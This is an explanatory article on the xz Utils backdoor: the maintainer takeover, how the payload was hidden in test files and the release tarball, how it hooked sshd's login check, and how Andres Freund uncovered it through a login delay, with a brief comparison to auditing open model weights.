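# How hidden backdoors in open-source software were found, and what this means for trusting released code and model weights

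## Open-source software, backdoors, and the path from source code to a running program

Software is open-source if anyone may read, change and pass on its source code, the text that programmers write. Volunteers write much open-source software, and companies depend on it heavily. Russ Cox, who led the development of the programming language Go for more than a decade, writes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that almost all closed-source programs contain open-source components too.

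A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way to access a system, or to trigger behaviour in it, that the program's users did not agree to. Attackers have slipped backdoors into open-source projects several times. The best-known case is xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools found on many Linux systems. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, announced that its two newest releases contained a backdoor aimed at the program administrators use to log in to servers.

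The source code of xz Utils was public, but users rarely run source code directly. They run a program that several people and machines have built from it, and a change at any step can reach their computers. Security engineers call a malicious change of this kind a supply chain attack. In a lecture on *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, Cox (2026) defined the open-source kind as the "nefarious alteration of a trusted open-source component" before delivery.

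### From a volunteer's edit to a user's machine

A volunteer who fixes a bug in liblzma, the part of xz Utils that other programs load to compress data, sends the project a patch, which is a short file listing the lines to remove and add. A maintainer, a person with the right to change the project's code and publish its releases, reads the patch and merges it into the repository, the public store of the source code and the history of its changes. For years xz Utils had a single maintainer, Lasse Collin, who described it in June 2022 as "an unpaid hobby project".

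Everyone later in the path relies on the maintainer's honesty and attention, and on the security of the server that holds the repository. Both have failed in other projects. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, lists a known attack for each step of the path. At the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap, a contractor with repository access added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. An attacker broke into the server of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes. Openness helps most at this step, because a change to the repository leaves a record that anyone can inspect. It helps less when the name on the record is a pseudonym, or when the changed file is compressed test data that reviewers can't read by eye.

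From time to time, the maintainer packs the source code into an archive, called the release tarball, and publishes it as a numbered release. The tarball often differs from the repository. Maintainers commonly add files they generated on their own machines, mostly scripts that prepare the software for building, so an extra file in the archive looks normal. Anyone who downloads the tarball is therefore trusting whoever packed it. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of the xz Utils backdoor was only in the tarballs. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, adds that the malicious files in the repository were harmless without trigger code, which was never in the repository.

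A digital signature doesn't close this gap. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan and had by then become a maintainer, made and signed both backdoored archives. The signatures were genuine, but they showed only who had packed the files, not whether the contents matched the repository.

Then somebody has to build the program. A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions, and scripts tell the compiler what to translate and in what order. The main command of the Go language, which its developers deliberately keep simple, still takes 714 commands to build from 297 packages, by Cox's count. Whoever controls the build machine, the compiler or the scripts can change the resulting program without touching the source code. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the intruders compromised the build system, which then added malicious behaviour to each new build. Outsiders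 can check for this kind of tampering if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source built in the same specified environment always gives identical output.

Most of the people who build liblzma work for distributions, organisations such as Debian or Fedora that build upstream software (software from the projects that write it) into an operating system. Their packagers build the release tarball and pass the result to users in stages. At Debian, a new version goes first into the "unstable" branch, then into "testing", and later into the stable release that cautious administrators install. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the first backdoored version entered unstable on 26 February 2024 and testing on 5 March.

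Users at this stage trust the distribution's packagers, who trust the upstream maintainers. Distributions run some checks. Debian records a cryptographic hash of each archive, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The xz attacker therefore could not quietly alter a version that Debian already had, and had to publish a new one. Cox concedes that this "didn't prevent the attack", though it did make it harder.

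Many components take a shorter route, through package registries such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. These are public services from which programs download ready-made components. An author uploads a finished package, and users can install it minutes later without a packager handling it first. The registry identifies authors by their accounts or by access tokens, which are long passwords used by programs, so anyone who steals a token can publish under the project's name.

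This happens far more often than anything like the xz campaign. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025), by Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, lists 18 compromises, all that Valsorda could find from those two years, and examines how attackers first got in. Five began with phishing, mostly fake e-mails that tricked maintainers into giving up their logins. Another five began with automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub that ran with high privileges on input from strangers. In two cases, including xz, and possibly in a third, maintainers had handed control to the attacker. The survey leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, so it cannot show how common those are. Attackers have continued to target release systems since then. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to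 Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes attackers who abused a project's release workflows to ship malicious versions of two of its products.

Hardly anyone installs the compression library liblzma for its own sake. It is usually installed as a dependency, a component that another program needs and loads, often without the user knowing. The xz attacker's target was OpenSSH, a login program that does not itself use liblzma. But Debian and several other distributions had modified its server, sshd, to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. The modified sshd loaded a library named libsystemd, which needed liblzma. As a result, sshd loaded liblzma on a great many servers, although OpenSSH's developers had never chosen to use it.

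Chains like this are normal, and most are longer. Cox calls Kubelet, a part of the server-management system Kubernetes, a fairly small program, yet it depends on 1,581 packages from 137 modules. Each module may have its own maintainers, with their own review habits and their own passwords that could be compromised. SLSA rates a program's security independently of its dependencies, so a good rating for the main program doesn't show that the modules it depends on are secure.

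The last step is running the program. When sshd starts, the operating system loads its libraries into the program's memory, and their code runs with the same privileges as the rest of sshd. Usually nothing isolates the compression code from the code that checks keys. The administrator who starts sshd is trusting every person and machine involved in the earlier steps, and could not name most of them.

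### Backdoors, vulnerabilities and ordinary malware

Experts have not settled on one definition of a backdoor. The glossary entry *backdoor* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers any undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. It does not require intent, so a test account that a developer forgot to remove would count. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, complained that no clear technical definition had reached wide consensus, and proposed that a mechanism is a backdoor only if it meets three tests, of intent, consent and access. The definition has to include intent if it is to distinguish sabotage from carelessness.

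*Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, divides a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In one of its examples, a D-Link home router, the input source is the network. The trigger is a check for whether the visitor's browser has identified itself with one particular string of characters. If it has, the payload skips the password check, and the visitor reaches the privileged state of a logged-in user. The router behaves normally for everyone else. The paper's definition is about access, but some hidden code does harm without letting anyone in, for instance by copying a user's secrets when it runs inside a particular app, so "trigger behaviour" belongs in the definition as well.

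A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. Heartbleed, which researchers found in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, was an innocent programming mistake. A malformed message made a server send back pieces of its memory, sometimes including secret keys. Vulnerabilities and backdoors overlap, because an attacker can plant a flaw on purpose. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US body on cyber defence, even defined a backdoor as "an intentionally designed vulnerability", a definition that the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces.

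Malware is the broadest of these terms. NIST uses it for software that someone puts into a system for a harmful purpose, which includes malicious backdoors. Ordinary malware need not hide inside a program that people already trust, or wait for a trigger. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reported on eight npm packages that attackers had published themselves. Users could avoid those packages by not installing them, but nobody could have avoided the xz backdoor that way, because the project was real and the software did its job.

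### Why code alone seldom proves intent

The D-Link backdoor was clearly intentional, since its secret string, read backwards, contains the words "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". Thomas and Francillon class a backdoor as intentional when the code itself leads openly from the trigger to the payload, and all eleven real-world examples in their table are of this kind. These examples don't show that most backdoors are so blatant, because a well-disguised one looks like a bug, and whoever finds it will probably report it as one.

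A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies a user's input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can use carefully chosen input to exploit this and take control of the program. Programmers have often made this mistake by accident, but a saboteur can write exactly the same code on purpose. Thomas and Francillon call the planted version a deniable backdoor and conclude that, on technical grounds alone, nobody can tell it from an accidental vulnerability.

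Investigators then have to look outside the code. They can search the project's history to find out who made the change and when, and ask whether it had a legitimate purpose. The evidence this yields is sometimes strong, but Thomas and Francillon warn that it rests on human intuition and is not proof. For example, in November 2021 Jia Tan replaced a function for printing text in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one, and the project accepted the change. It would probably have looked like carelessness if anyone else had made it. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, call the change suspicious but could not say whether it was related to the xz backdoor.

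Even when code is unmistakably malicious, the code alone doesn't show whose intent it was. When Freund announced the xz backdoor, either the person who had committed the code was involved or someone had taken over that person's system. Freund thought a takeover was less likely because, over several weeks, the committer had written to various mailing lists about supposed fixes for the errors that the backdoor was causing.

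### Infiltration time and dwell time

In a case like xz, infiltration time is the period from the attacker's first contact with the project to the first malicious release, and dwell time is the period from that release to its discovery.

Jia Tan's first patch reached the xz mailing list on 29 October 2021. The first malicious release, version 5.6.0, came out on 24 February 2024. The infiltration time was therefore 848 days, or about two years and four months. Freund disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, which gives a dwell time of 34 days. (Freund had alerted Debian and other distributions privately the day before.)

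The infiltration of the xz project went unnoticed for years, but the files containing the backdoor entered the repository only on 23 February 2024, one day before the release. Before then, even a perfect scanner would have had no backdoor to find. Lins and colleagues knew of nothing malicious in Jia Tan's first contributions, and the very first patch only added a settings file for text editors. No one outside the operation knows whether the plan existed on the day of that patch, so the plot may not have lasted the full 848 days of contact.

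The two periods call for different defences. A long infiltration is a problem of deciding whom to trust with a project, while a long dwell time means the checks on published software are failing. Either can be long without the other. The npm campaign that Arghire described had been running for roughly three years, since August 2023, and needed no infiltration because the attackers published their own packages.

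### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are learned in training and determine what the model does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data. The weights are distributed much like other software. Someone uploads the file to a public site, and a program on the user's machine loads it. A hash can confirm that the file arrived unchanged. But a reviewer cannot read weights line by line like source code and find a rule such as "if this phrase appears, do that", because what the model has learned is spread across many numbers that mean little individually. A compiled program is also hard to read, but someone can rebuild it from its source code and compare the results. The nearest equivalent for weights is the training data together with the code and settings of the training run, and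 a downloader seldom has all of these.

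## How the xz Utils backdoor was planted and hidden

Jia Tan won control of the xz Utils releases mostly by doing useful work. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's code history, GitHub records and mailing list. They found malicious code in only eight commits (recorded changes to the repository). Documentation and translations made up the largest part of Jia Tan's contributions. Such work keeps a contributor visible, and few people check it closely. When Collin later reviewed the commits one by one for Tukaani, the project's website, he usually marked them just "OK".

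### From first patch to maintainer

Jia Tan sent the first patch on 29 October 2021 and a second one a month later, which fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Jia Tan also began to review other people's code. Przymus and Durieux judge that these reviews were reasonable, even where the code was complicated. In February 2022, Collin merged the first commit authored by Jia Tan.

On 22 April 2022 somebody using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that Collin had not yet merged a Jia Tan patch: "Patches spend years on this mailing list." The patch was three days old, and Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that "my resources are too limited", and added that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future.

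The tone grew harsher in June. Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, and that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied the next day that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. A week later Kumar accused Collin of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy about the illness, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work because "the community desires more". On 29 June Collin replied that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

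The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the pressure worked. But the pressure may only have sped things up. On 19 May, almost three weeks before Kumar demanded a new maintainer, Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan, who was already helping in private.

Nobody has proved that the complainers worked with Jia Tan, but the circumstances are suspicious. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their e-mail addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* reported that the accounts using the e-mail service Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of the user's first post or a few days before. A user can generate a new key for an old account, so the accounts themselves may be older. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between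 the accounts. In March 2024, however, Debian received requests for the backdoored version from more addresses of this kind. One group of strangers might have appeared by chance, but it is much harder to believe that two did, each asking for exactly what the attacker needed at the time.

Control passed to Jia Tan gradually. By September 2022 Jia Tan was announcing the plan for the next release. On 30 November Collin replaced a personal address for bug reports with one that reached both of them, and by 30 December Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the repository. Collin built one more release, 5.4.1, in January 2023, and Jia Tan built the next, 5.4.2, on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022, but the March date is probably safer because the timeline lists the version that Jia Tan tagged and built.

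Two days after that release, Jia Tan became the project's contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds crashes in open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs. Collin approved the change. From then on, bugs the service found in xz went to Jia Tan first.

On 22 June 2023 a contributor named Hans Jansen, who also has no other presence online, sent two patches that made xz use indirect functions, or ifuncs. An ifunc lets a library carry several versions of the same function, such as a faster one for newer processors. A small piece of code called a resolver chooses between them when a program starts. The patches sped up a checksum calculation slightly. They also made code inside liblzma run while the program that had loaded it was still starting, and the backdoor later depended on this. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged the result.

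Przymus and Durieux could not tell whether the ifunc patches were a genuine improvement or part of the plan. The project has since removed ifunc support. It has also dropped Jansen from its list of authors, according to a revised copy of the list in FreeBSD, an operating system that includes xz.

In July 2023 Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to disable ifuncs when testing xz, because they clashed with one of its error detectors. Lins and colleagues accept that the compatibility problem existed. An automated check at OSS-Fuzz labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a registered contact with a history of contributions to xz. OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of a project OSS-Fuzz tests.

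### Test files that nobody could read

The backdoor itself entered the repository on 23 February 2024, inside two files that looked like test data. (Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January, but Collin's review describes the January change as preparation.)

Developers test a compression library on strange and damaged files to make sure it handles them safely. The xz project had kept a folder of such files since long before Jia Tan arrived. According to a note in the folder, many of them were made by hand, so there was no better source code for them "than the files themselves".

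The attacker presented one of the new files as a deliberately corrupted archive. It was a valid archive in which the attacker had swapped a few byte values for others, and reversing the swaps made it possible to extract a short script. The attacker presented the other file as an ordinary large archive. Once decompressed, it consisted of 1,024-byte blocks of filler alternating with 2,048-byte blocks of data. With the filler removed, the data contained a longer script and the compiled backdoor, each further disguised with a simple cipher. The attacker needed only standard command-line tools, according to an analysis of these layers published on the blog gynvael.coldwind.pl the day after the disclosure.

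Code review failed here because a reviewer who opened the files would have seen meaningless bytes, which such files normally contain. The ciphers would probably have defeated automatic scanners too, because even someone who extracted the right blocks would not have recognised them as compressed data.

According to Collin's review, the project's test script picks up every file in the folder, so adding a file is enough to have it tested. This contradicts Freund's remark that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files. Unused files could have been a clue for a careful reviewer, but a reviewer would have done better to ask how Jia Tan had made them. Collin now writes that he wants "proper files along with a generator program", meaning a readable program that produces the test data.

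Changing such files later is risky because finished test files seldom need updates. The compiled backdoor had a bug that caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes, so Jia Tan had to replace both files on 9 March. Jia Tan claimed to have made the originals from random data on a local machine, and to have used a fixed starting value for the new ones so that others could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1, released the same day, added a way to avoid replacing files. Its hidden script searched the test folder for certain marker bytes and would run any code between them, so the attacker could update the script by adding a new test file. No file with the markers existed yet, but the attacker evidently expected to maintain the backdoor for some time.

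### A build script that only the tarball contained

The backdoor needed a line of code to unpack the test files during the build. Anyone could have seen such a line in the repository, so the attacker put it in a support script that only the tarball contained.

The script, build-to-host.m4, is normally a harmless standard file. Jia Tan's copy had some extra lines, a higher version number (30 instead of 3) and a more recent copyright year. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), a line-by-line analysis, calls the changes "fairly plausible" to anyone who thought to check. The extra lines found the test file without naming it, by searching the source folder for a pattern of characters that only the "corrupted" archive contained.

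Jia Tan had also added build-to-host.m4 to the list of files that the repository leaves out. Lins and colleagues treat this as an essential step of the attack. Collin points out in his review that the entry is correct, because the build tools generate this file along with several similar ones. Both are probably right, since the attacker could rely on a convention that honest projects also follow.

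Everyone who read the repository or built xz from it missed this layer. Besides the tarballs that Jia Tan had packed, the GitHub release page offered archives that GitHub had generated from the repository, and these did not contain the line. Comparing the two would have shown the altered script among many harmless differences.

### Conditions on the build

The script continued only on Linux with an x86-64 processor, the type in most servers and PCs, and only with the GNU compiler and linker. The machine also had to be building a package for Debian or for a distribution that uses the RPM package format, such as Fedora, and ifuncs had to be switched on. If any condition failed, as happened on most machines, the script stopped silently and the build produced a clean library.

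Because of these conditions, a developer who tested the release by downloading the tarball and building it by hand would normally have got a library without the backdoor, even on the right kind of machine. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

OSS-Fuzz does not build Debian or RPM packages, so it would probably never have run the backdoor, with or without ifuncs. At most, the request to disable ifuncs in OSS-Fuzz builds kept its reports from drawing attention to the new ifunc code.

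The attacker made mistakes in these scripts. One script in version 5.6.1 tests five times in a row whether it is running on Linux. The next script tests for this again, but that test has no effect because it is missing two spaces.

### A compiled object inside liblzma

When the conditions were met, the script edited the generated instructions for building liblzma. It scattered its new lines through the file so that nobody would see them together, and gave them names similar to those around them. During the build, these lines unpacked about 88 kilobytes of machine code into a file named like a normal by-product of compiling xz's checksum functions. The linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program or library, then added that code to liblzma.

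An audit of the source code could not have found this part of the backdoor, because it was already compiled and neither the repository nor the tarball contained its source code. Someone who read every line of the library's own code would have found only the ifunc resolvers that the backdoor used to start running.

A second piece of sabotage remains unexplained. In late February 2024, a stray full stop at the start of a line in one of xz's build files broke the test for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files so that a bug in it does less damage. Builds that used this file silently left the protection out. But Landlock protects the xz command, not liblzma, so the change did not help the attack on sshd. It may have been preparation for something else, according to the timeline.

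### From liblzma to the login check

The backdoored library, liblzma, reached sshd through the distributions' systemd patch. The patched sshd needed only one function from libsystemd, to report that the server had started, but it loaded all of libsystemd and, with it, liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not apply such a patch, so the backdoor could not reach sshd there. OpenSSH's developers are known for caution, but their review could not help because neither the patch nor liblzma was part of their code.

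The systemd project nearly removed the link to liblzma in time to block the backdoor. On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, as one of several changes to reduce its dependencies, and the project merged the proposal on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew this change was coming and hurried. The proposal cannot have prompted version 5.6.0 of xz, which had come out five days earlier, but people had mentioned the idea publicly in late January, so the attacker could have seen it before the release.

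Once liblzma was inside sshd, the backdoor had to take over a function from a different library. When a program starts, the dynamic loader fills in a table with the memory address of each outside function the program uses. In sshd, it fills in the whole table at once and then makes it read-only, so that an attacker who later finds a bug cannot redirect a function. The resolvers for xz's checksum functions run just before the table is made read-only, and in the backdoored library they called the attacker's code.

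The attacker targeted RSA_public_decrypt, a function in the encryption library that sshd uses. Its address was not in the table yet, so the backdoor installed an audit hook, a loader feature that notified it as the loader looked up each function. When the loader looked up RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor replaced the address in the table with the address of its own code and then removed the hook.

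The backdoor had finished before the table became read-only, so this otherwise good defence against tampering after start-up did not stop it. The setting that makes sshd look up all its functions at the start is also a security measure, but it guaranteed that the attacker's code would run early enough. If a build of liblzma lacked the same setting, the malicious script added it.

When someone logs in with an RSA key, sshd calls RSA_public_decrypt to help check the signature. After the change, that call went to the attacker's code, which examined the key data the visitor sent. If the data held a command prepared with the attacker's private key, the code ran it with full administrator rights before the login was complete. According to Przymus and Durieux, the attacker could also log in with any password. For other visitors, the real function did the normal check.

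Testing a server over the network could not reveal the backdoor, because triggering it required the private key and the server responded normally to both successful and failed logins.

The backdoor also included checks to avoid detection by people studying it. Freund found that it ran only if sshd was started from its usual location and certain settings from a terminal session or debugging tool were absent. It also seemed to detect some debuggers. A suspicious engineer who started sshd by hand would therefore often have seen nothing wrong. These precautions did not hide the extra time the code added to each login, which Freund noticed.

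### Getting the release into distributions

Most administrators install a new version only when their distribution offers it, so cautious packagers could still have stopped the attack. The attacker lobbied them directly. On 27 February 2024, three days after the release of 5.6.0, Jia Tan began e-mailing Richard Jones, a Red Hat employee, to get that version into Fedora 40. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, which it did two days later. On 28 March, the day Freund privately alerted Debian, Jia Tan filed the same request with Ubuntu.

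Other moves look suspicious mainly in hindsight. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that Jia Tan changed the project's security policy to try to contain the disclosure of any flaws. Collin remembers having already asked Jia Tan to simplify some related forms, and a simpler policy seemed reasonable. They disagreed about how long people should keep a reported flaw private. Collin thought 21 to 30 days was enough, while Jia Tan wanted to keep the period at 90 days.

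The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains its own copy of the xz decompression code. On 20 March Collin sent patches that would have named him and Jia Tan as its maintainers, giving Jia Tan an official role in the most widely used part of Linux. The patches reached linux-next, where kernel developers try out upcoming changes, but never the main kernel. The timeline reports no sign that Collin meant any harm.

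### Who was behind Jia Tan

The attacker's identity was still unknown in July 2026 (FOSS Force, 2026), and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that it may never become known.

The most discussed evidence is the time stamps on Jia Tan's commits. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) counted 676 commits in UTC+8, the time zone that includes China, and only 14 in UTC+2 or UTC+3. Some analysts read the 14 as slips that revealed a programmer in eastern Europe or the Middle East. Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger argued that Jia Tan had probably falsified the time zone and actually worked in UTC+2 or UTC+3.

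At least some of the 14 commits have a simpler explanation. Collin works in Finland, where clocks are two hours ahead of UTC in winter and three in summer. He wrote in his review that he or Jia Tan sometimes committed work in the other's name, by agreement, and that a routine command for tidying a project's history can reset the dates. One commit that analysts had found suspicious because of its time zone was made in the other's name in this way.

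The hours at which Jia Tan committed code do not establish a location either. By Colomar's count, about 85% of the commits fell between noon and 5 p.m. UTC. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) rejected the eastern European reading and pointed out that noon UTC is 8 a.m. on the US east coast, when an office worker might start. But the same five hours run from mid-afternoon to early evening in eastern Europe, and from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. in China, when a volunteer with a day job might be programming. These readings also assume that the time stamps are genuine. On the Openwall mailing list (2024), where Colomar posted the counts, someone replied that anyone can fake a time zone, so nobody can reliably tell where Jia Tan was.

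In April 2024 the American security researcher Dave Aitel suggested that the operation fitted the pattern of APT29, a hacking group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Another researcher, known as The Grugq, also suspected the SVR, which had earlier compromised SolarWinds. The argument rests on similar working methods, since both the attacker and APT29 were patient, technically skilled and careful about staying anonymous. Other intelligence services and well-funded criminal groups could have worked in the same way. There is no public evidence of the kind that normally supports such a claim, such as a server or piece of code that APT29 had used before. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a hacking group or a single rogue developer was responsible.

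The number of people involved is also uncertain. Hackaday thought there was more than one developer, and the xz project's own list of authors now refers to Jia Tan "and the team behind him", but gives no evidence for that wording. The supporting accounts and the range of skills make a team plausible, although one persistent person could have run all the accounts.

### Support for lone maintainers since 2024

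The unidentified attacker had picked a project with one tired volunteer in charge. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* stresses that Collin was not to blame and calls the affair a "systems problem". In a post from the day of the disclosure, preserved in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, one programmer hoped for an industry-wide reckoning with companies that base whole products on "one overworked person" without supporting them.

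On 15 April 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, jointly warned that the attack on xz "may not be an isolated incident". Strangers had approached JavaScript projects in a similar way. The foundations told maintainers to watch for "friendly yet aggressive and persistent pursuit" of maintainer status by people the community hardly knew.

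The advice is sensible but hard to follow. Przymus and Durieux point out that Jia Tan's behaviour was often indistinguishable from that of an enthusiastic, skilled contributor. A maintainer who distrusts everyone who behaves this way will soon have no help with the project. The supporting accounts would have been easier to spot, since they contributed almost nothing except complaints.

Lins and colleagues considered several remedies. A project can require a second person to approve every change, but this only works if a second person is available, and in xz the obvious candidate was Jia Tan. Verifying people's legal identities before making them maintainers would deter some impostors, but criminals can steal identities or bribe their owners, and developers of privacy software may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Companies that earn money from a library could lend its maintainer programmers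 when the workload is high. Lins and colleagues also favour paying maintainers properly, partly because someone with a secure income has more time for reviews and costs more to bribe.

The xz project is in better shape than before. Collin spent weeks reviewing almost three years of commits, and published the review with a clean release on 29 May 2024. A long-standing contributor to Gentoo and xz became the second maintainer. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who took part in the project after the disclosure, only five of whom had been active in the months before it. Many probably came out of curiosity, but the project has remained busier than it was before Jia Tan arrived. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025, although Finnish fundraising law prevents him from accepting donations from people in Finland. He was still publishing releases in March 2026.

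After the backdoor was discovered, volunteers wrote a tool that searches distribution packages for similar ones, and the OpenSSH developers looked for ways to make the systemd patch unnecessary. Funding has been slower to reach projects like xz Utils. Mastronardi acknowledges that investment in open source is growing and that large companies pay the engineers who write most of the Linux kernel. But many of the small components that other software depends on are still maintained by a handful of volunteers, often unpaid.

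## How a half-second delay exposed the xz backdoor

Freund found the backdoor in March 2024 while measuring a change to PostgreSQL, an open-source database he had worked on for about 15 years. A colleague's patch made PostgreSQL faster at reading from disk, and Freund wanted to check that it did not slow down queries whose data was already in memory. The slowdown was only 1 or 2%, so he needed a machine doing nothing else to measure it.

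### From a noisy benchmark to liblzma

Freund's benchmark results varied too much between runs. On the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), recorded ten days after the disclosure, he described looking through the running processes for the cause. Every so often, a copy of sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time. The machine ran Debian's unstable branch and accepted connections from the internet, so strangers' programs kept trying to log in with guessed usernames. Such attempts are normal, but sshd should use almost no processor time to reject them.

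Freund corrected a commenter on LWN who thought a slow login had given the backdoor away. Posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, he explained that he had seen the processor use and hadn't noticed anything while logging in himself.

Freund put off investigating the delay a couple of times before he profiled sshd with perf, a tool that records which code the processor is running. sshd was spending much of its time in liblzma, a compression library, but perf could not name the function responsible. A missing name often means missing debugging information, and at first he thought the profiler might be wrong. But sshd has no reason to compress anything when it rejects an unknown user.

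After about half an hour, this began to look familiar. About a month earlier, following some package updates, his automated PostgreSQL tests had produced an odd warning from Valgrind, the memory checker. He was about to travel, so he silenced the warning and forgot about it. Luckily, he still had his command history from that time, and he could see from it that the warning had also led to liblzma.

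Freund then used a debugger to find out when the delay occurred. It came before sshd's own code started running, while the dynamic loader was still connecting the program to its libraries. Those libraries aren't large enough for this step to take noticeable time. The time was going into _get_cpuid, a function that, judging by its name, should only identify the processor type. When Freund stepped through it one instruction at a time, it was clearly doing far more. Within a couple of hours he was sure something was wrong, but it took him a few days to find out where the problem came from.

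### What the timings show

In his announcement, Freund reported that a refused login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it, a difference of 0.508 seconds.

These times cover the whole exchange, as measured on the client, the program that asks to log in. The client used 0.208 seconds of processor time in both cases. The remaining time rose from 0.091 to 0.599 seconds, more than sixfold, because the client was waiting longer for the server to answer.

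In a second measurement, Freund timed how long sshd took to print its help text, which involves no network connection or login and should be almost instant. It took about 0.5 seconds with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds with it inactive. This difference is nearly the same as the login delay, which suggests that almost all of that delay came from starting the program. Logins were slower because sshd starts a new copy of itself for each connection.

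The backdoor spent the extra half second searching symbol tables, which match each library's function names to their addresses in memory. It needed the addresses of the functions it would call or replace. This search is normally very fast, but the attacker had stored the names in a disguised lookup structure instead of as readable text, which an analyst might have spotted in the file. The code walked through this structure for every symbol in the loaded libraries, which took several processor cycles per character.

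According to Freund, the delay was nearly all computing, with no computationally intensive cryptography involved. With less disguise, the search might have taken a few hundred microseconds, and he would probably have noticed nothing. The attacker could also have put off most of the lookups until later in a connection. So the delay came from trying to hide the code from people who might read it, and wasn't necessary for a backdoor in sshd.

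### Why sshd looked normal in a terminal

When Freund started sshd by hand, the slowdown disappeared. It came back when systemd started the program.

He eventually worked out most of the conditions for the backdoor to run. The program had to be in its usual location, and LANG, a setting that holds the user's language, had to be present. TERM, which describes the terminal window, had to be absent, as did two settings used to examine the dynamic loader. A server that systemd starts in the background meets all of these conditions, but one started from a terminal usually doesn't, because TERM is almost always set there.

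This slowed Freund down, but the difference between the two ways of starting sshd was itself suspicious. Once he knew the conditions, he could reproduce the delay without a running server by asking sshd for its help text with only the LANG environment variable set. If he also set TERM, the delay disappeared.

That gave him two runs of the same program that differed in a single setting. He recorded both with Intel Processor Trace, a hardware feature that logs the path a program takes through its code, and looked for the point where the paths diverged. The recording worked even where the debugger had been unreliable. An ordinary bug might have been harder to pin down, because ordinary bugs can seldom be turned on and off with a setting.

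### From Debian's package to the upstream tarball

Freund first blamed Debian. He had tried to reproduce the problem by building liblzma himself, but he happened to download the archive that GitHub generates from the repository, which lacked the line that set off the hidden script. His build was therefore clean, while Debian's was not. He also saw the malicious line in Debian's copy of the source, so he thought that Debian's packager had added it or that someone had broken into the packager's system.

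The build process also confused him. The compiler seemed to process the same source file twice, and the build instructions hid the command responsible. He finally found which part had changed by using an option that prints commands without running them.

Andres Freund was writing a report for Debian alone when he found the same line in the tarball that the xz project had published. He then checked who had added the test files that the script unpacked, and saw that the same person had made suspicious changes on several days. He would normally have written to the project's security contact, but the contact was Jia Tan, who had made those changes.

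On 28 March Freund alerted Debian, and then a private mailing list for distributions' security teams. He knew that a hidden script ran during the build. Before going public the next day, he also discovered that the resulting code redirected a function in sshd. By then, Florian Weimer had extracted the injected code, and Vegard Nossum had written a script to check whether a system was likely to be vulnerable.

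Distributions had only a day to prepare, whereas researchers who find an accidental vulnerability often keep it private for months while others write a fix. Freund argued on the podcast that a backdoor is different because somebody already knows how to use it, and here the fix was only to go back to an older version. Some people thought even a day was too long, but Freund was afraid that with less time, other criminals would work out how to use the backdoor before the distributions had safe packages ready. Nobody yet knew that using it required the attacker's private key.

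### The Valgrind errors on Fedora

Other people had come close to finding the backdoor more than three weeks earlier. On 4 March, Scott told Fedora that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests for a monitoring program had begun to fail over the weekend (*Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so*, 2024). The failing tests apparently all used Valgrind, which reported that code in liblzma was making invalid writes to memory.

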